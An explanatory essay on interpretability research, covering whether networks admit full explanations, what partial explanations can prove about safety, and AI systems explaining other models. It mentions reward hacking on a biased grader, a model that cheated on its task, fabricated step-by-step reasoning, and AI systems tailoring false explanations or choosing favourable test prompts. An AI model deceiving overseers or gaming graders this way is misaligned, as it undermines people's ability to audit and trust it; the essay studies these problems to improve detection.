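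Some evidence supports his claim, which is about conceptual size rather than length. Lindsey and colleagues call complexity their most consistent finding. Almost every prompt they studied involved several mechanisms working in parallel, and a faithful account of even a simple answer seemed to need an overwhelmingly large graph.

But some of that complexity may come from the tools. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because their method had divided "say 'during'" into many narrower features. Better units than these features might give a smaller graph.

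Dai's guess also applies only to networks trained for capability alone. Sparse training shows that small networks are easier to read when they are also optimised for readability, but nobody knows how large the trade-off would be in a human-level network.

Some people reply that large models of the world can be useful and readable even if no single person understands all of them. Their examples include the Unity game engine, Pixar's software for rendering films and a simulator of global epidemics. As with Linux and its drivers, a specialist can repair one part without understanding the others. But people designed those programs in parts and wrote down what each part was for. A trained network doesn't come divided into documented parts, and it may not divide nearly as cleanly. Any system general enough to match people may also be unreadable, however its makers built it.

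In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) makes the stronger claim that for some decisions of an advanced AI system, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. He imagines a network that decides on mortgages from a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred facts and all the network's parameters would explain nothing to the applicant. Naming the two most important would be clear but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

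His conclusion is hard to avoid if a completely accurate explanation has to include everything that contributed, but an applicant usually just wants to know why the bank approved the loan. Suppose the network approves everyone with a score above 0. Income and repayment history give this applicant 9 points, and each of the other 98 facts can add or subtract at most 0.05. Together those 98 facts can change the score by no more than 4.9, so income and repayment history guarantee the loan. That explanation is short and fully accurate, although nobody could calculate the exact score from it. If each of the other facts could change the score by 0.2, they could take away 19.6 points, and the same explanation would be wrong. A partial explanation can therefore be enough if everything it omits has too little effect to change the decision.

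Yampolskiy also relies on the counting argument about short programs, which doesn't show that any particular network or decision lacks a short explanation. He adds that an AI system could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but would then sometimes make worse decisions.

His remaining argument is that some explanations would take more intelligence to follow than anyone has. This may well be true, but people can often check things they could never have worked out. His own example is a chess program that justifies giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. A beginner can check any one line of play, but if the opponent had three possible replies at each of 11 moves, there would be 177,147 lines, and the beginner would need a computer or a shorter argument to be sure of them all.

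### Full explanations and useful ones

Researchers argued throughout 2025 about whether to aim for full explanations. In May, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. They thought that a network might be so complex that an explanation in terms of its small parts would be far too long for people to grasp, and preferred to study its large-scale patterns. Late in the year, Nanda's team announced that it had moved away from complete reverse engineering and towards problems where it could show that partial understanding helped. Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse networks, responded by defending the original ambition.

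Researchers who settle for partial findings can quickly learn whether their work is useful. For example, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model suspicious search results, and the lens revealed that the model had recognised a prompt injection, an attempt to slip instructions into the text it reads. Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of that possibility on a first reading. The finding was useful even without an explanation of how the model had recognised the attack.

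The argument for seeking a complete explanation of a network is that a convincing explanation of one part is easy to mistake for the truth. Researchers who have to account for everything soon discover what their explanation leaves out, as the Alignment Research Center did when it could not derive the accuracy of its 432-parameter network. So far, though, the most nearly complete explanations are of small networks or simple tasks.

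### Safety claims from partial explanations

A partial explanation can show that something dangerous is present. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". If changing such a representation also changes the behaviour, it hardly matters that most of the network remains unexplained.

It is much harder to show that a model contains nothing dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a harmful mechanism, and that a method would find it a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%. A method that caught 99% of such mechanisms would lower it to about 0.1%. Nobody knows the detection rate for attribution graphs, but Lindsey and colleagues say that failing to find a problem would justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking a model safe.

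As with Bun's reviewing agents, repeating the search helps less if every search has the same weakness. Attribution graphs do share a weakness, since they all leave out how attention patterns form.

The unexplained part may also include harmful behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues found that routine behaviour often doesn't depend on the words the lens picks out. For instance, Sonnet 4.5 can break lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the lens, although a number appears when someone asks it for the width. If training made a harmful behaviour equally routine, the lens might not reveal it.

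Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit the known biases of an automated grader. One bias was towards recipes containing chocolate, and the model recommended chocolate for soup. Features representing the grader's biases contributed to this answer, but most of the influence came from other pathways, which promoted chocolate in any recipe and didn't involve those features. An auditor who stopped after finding the bias features would have missed most of the mechanism.

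The mortgage example suggests that a safety claim would need a limit on how much the omitted parts can affect the output. Tests on circuits don't provide one. Gao and colleagues showed that their circuits were enough for certain tasks, but the rest of the network may matter on other inputs. Explaining one answer can help somebody catch a bad decision as it happens, but a claim that a system is safe to release also has to cover situations nobody has tried.

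People can sometimes limit a network from the outside instead. The seL4 kernel confined a whole Linux system that nobody had verified, and a similar boundary could restrict what a network can reach. People could then show what the network cannot reach without explaining how it works.

### When one AI system explains another

Because models have so many features, researchers have tried having AI systems write the explanations. In 2023 OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe each of the 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron was active and wrote a short description of what activated it. To test each description, the researchers had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activity on other text, then compared the prediction with the real activity. Only a little over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

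In newer systems called natural language autoencoders, one network turns a model's internal activity into a written description, and a second network reconstructs the activity from that description. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains the right information, but a person could still misread it, because two networks trained together might come to use some words with unusual meanings.

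AI agents can also carry out a whole investigation of another model. Gurnee and colleagues gave one such agent the Jacobian lens. According to Nanda, the lens was about as useful as natural language autoencoders in some settings but worse in others, including when a model had cheated on its task. He was unsure whether the reference answers for the comparison were correct, because they depended on the autoencoders.

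A model's explanations of itself are no more reliable. Dehaene and colleagues note that a model's account of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it got the result. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku uses separate circuits for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. They also found that what looked like ordinary step-by-step reasoning was sometimes Haiku working backwards from an answer and making up an intermediate value that would lead to it. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced system could tailor its false explanations to the weaknesses of the person reading them.

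Someone who reads and accepts an AI-written explanation knows mainly that a usually reliable system produced it. They know more if the explanation makes a prediction they can test without the system's help. For example, anyone with access to the model can replace Texas with California and see whether the answer becomes Sacramento. The result means the same no matter who suggested the experiment. But unlike a proof, the experiment covers only the prompts somebody tried. If the AI system also picks the prompts, it can pick ones where its explanation holds.
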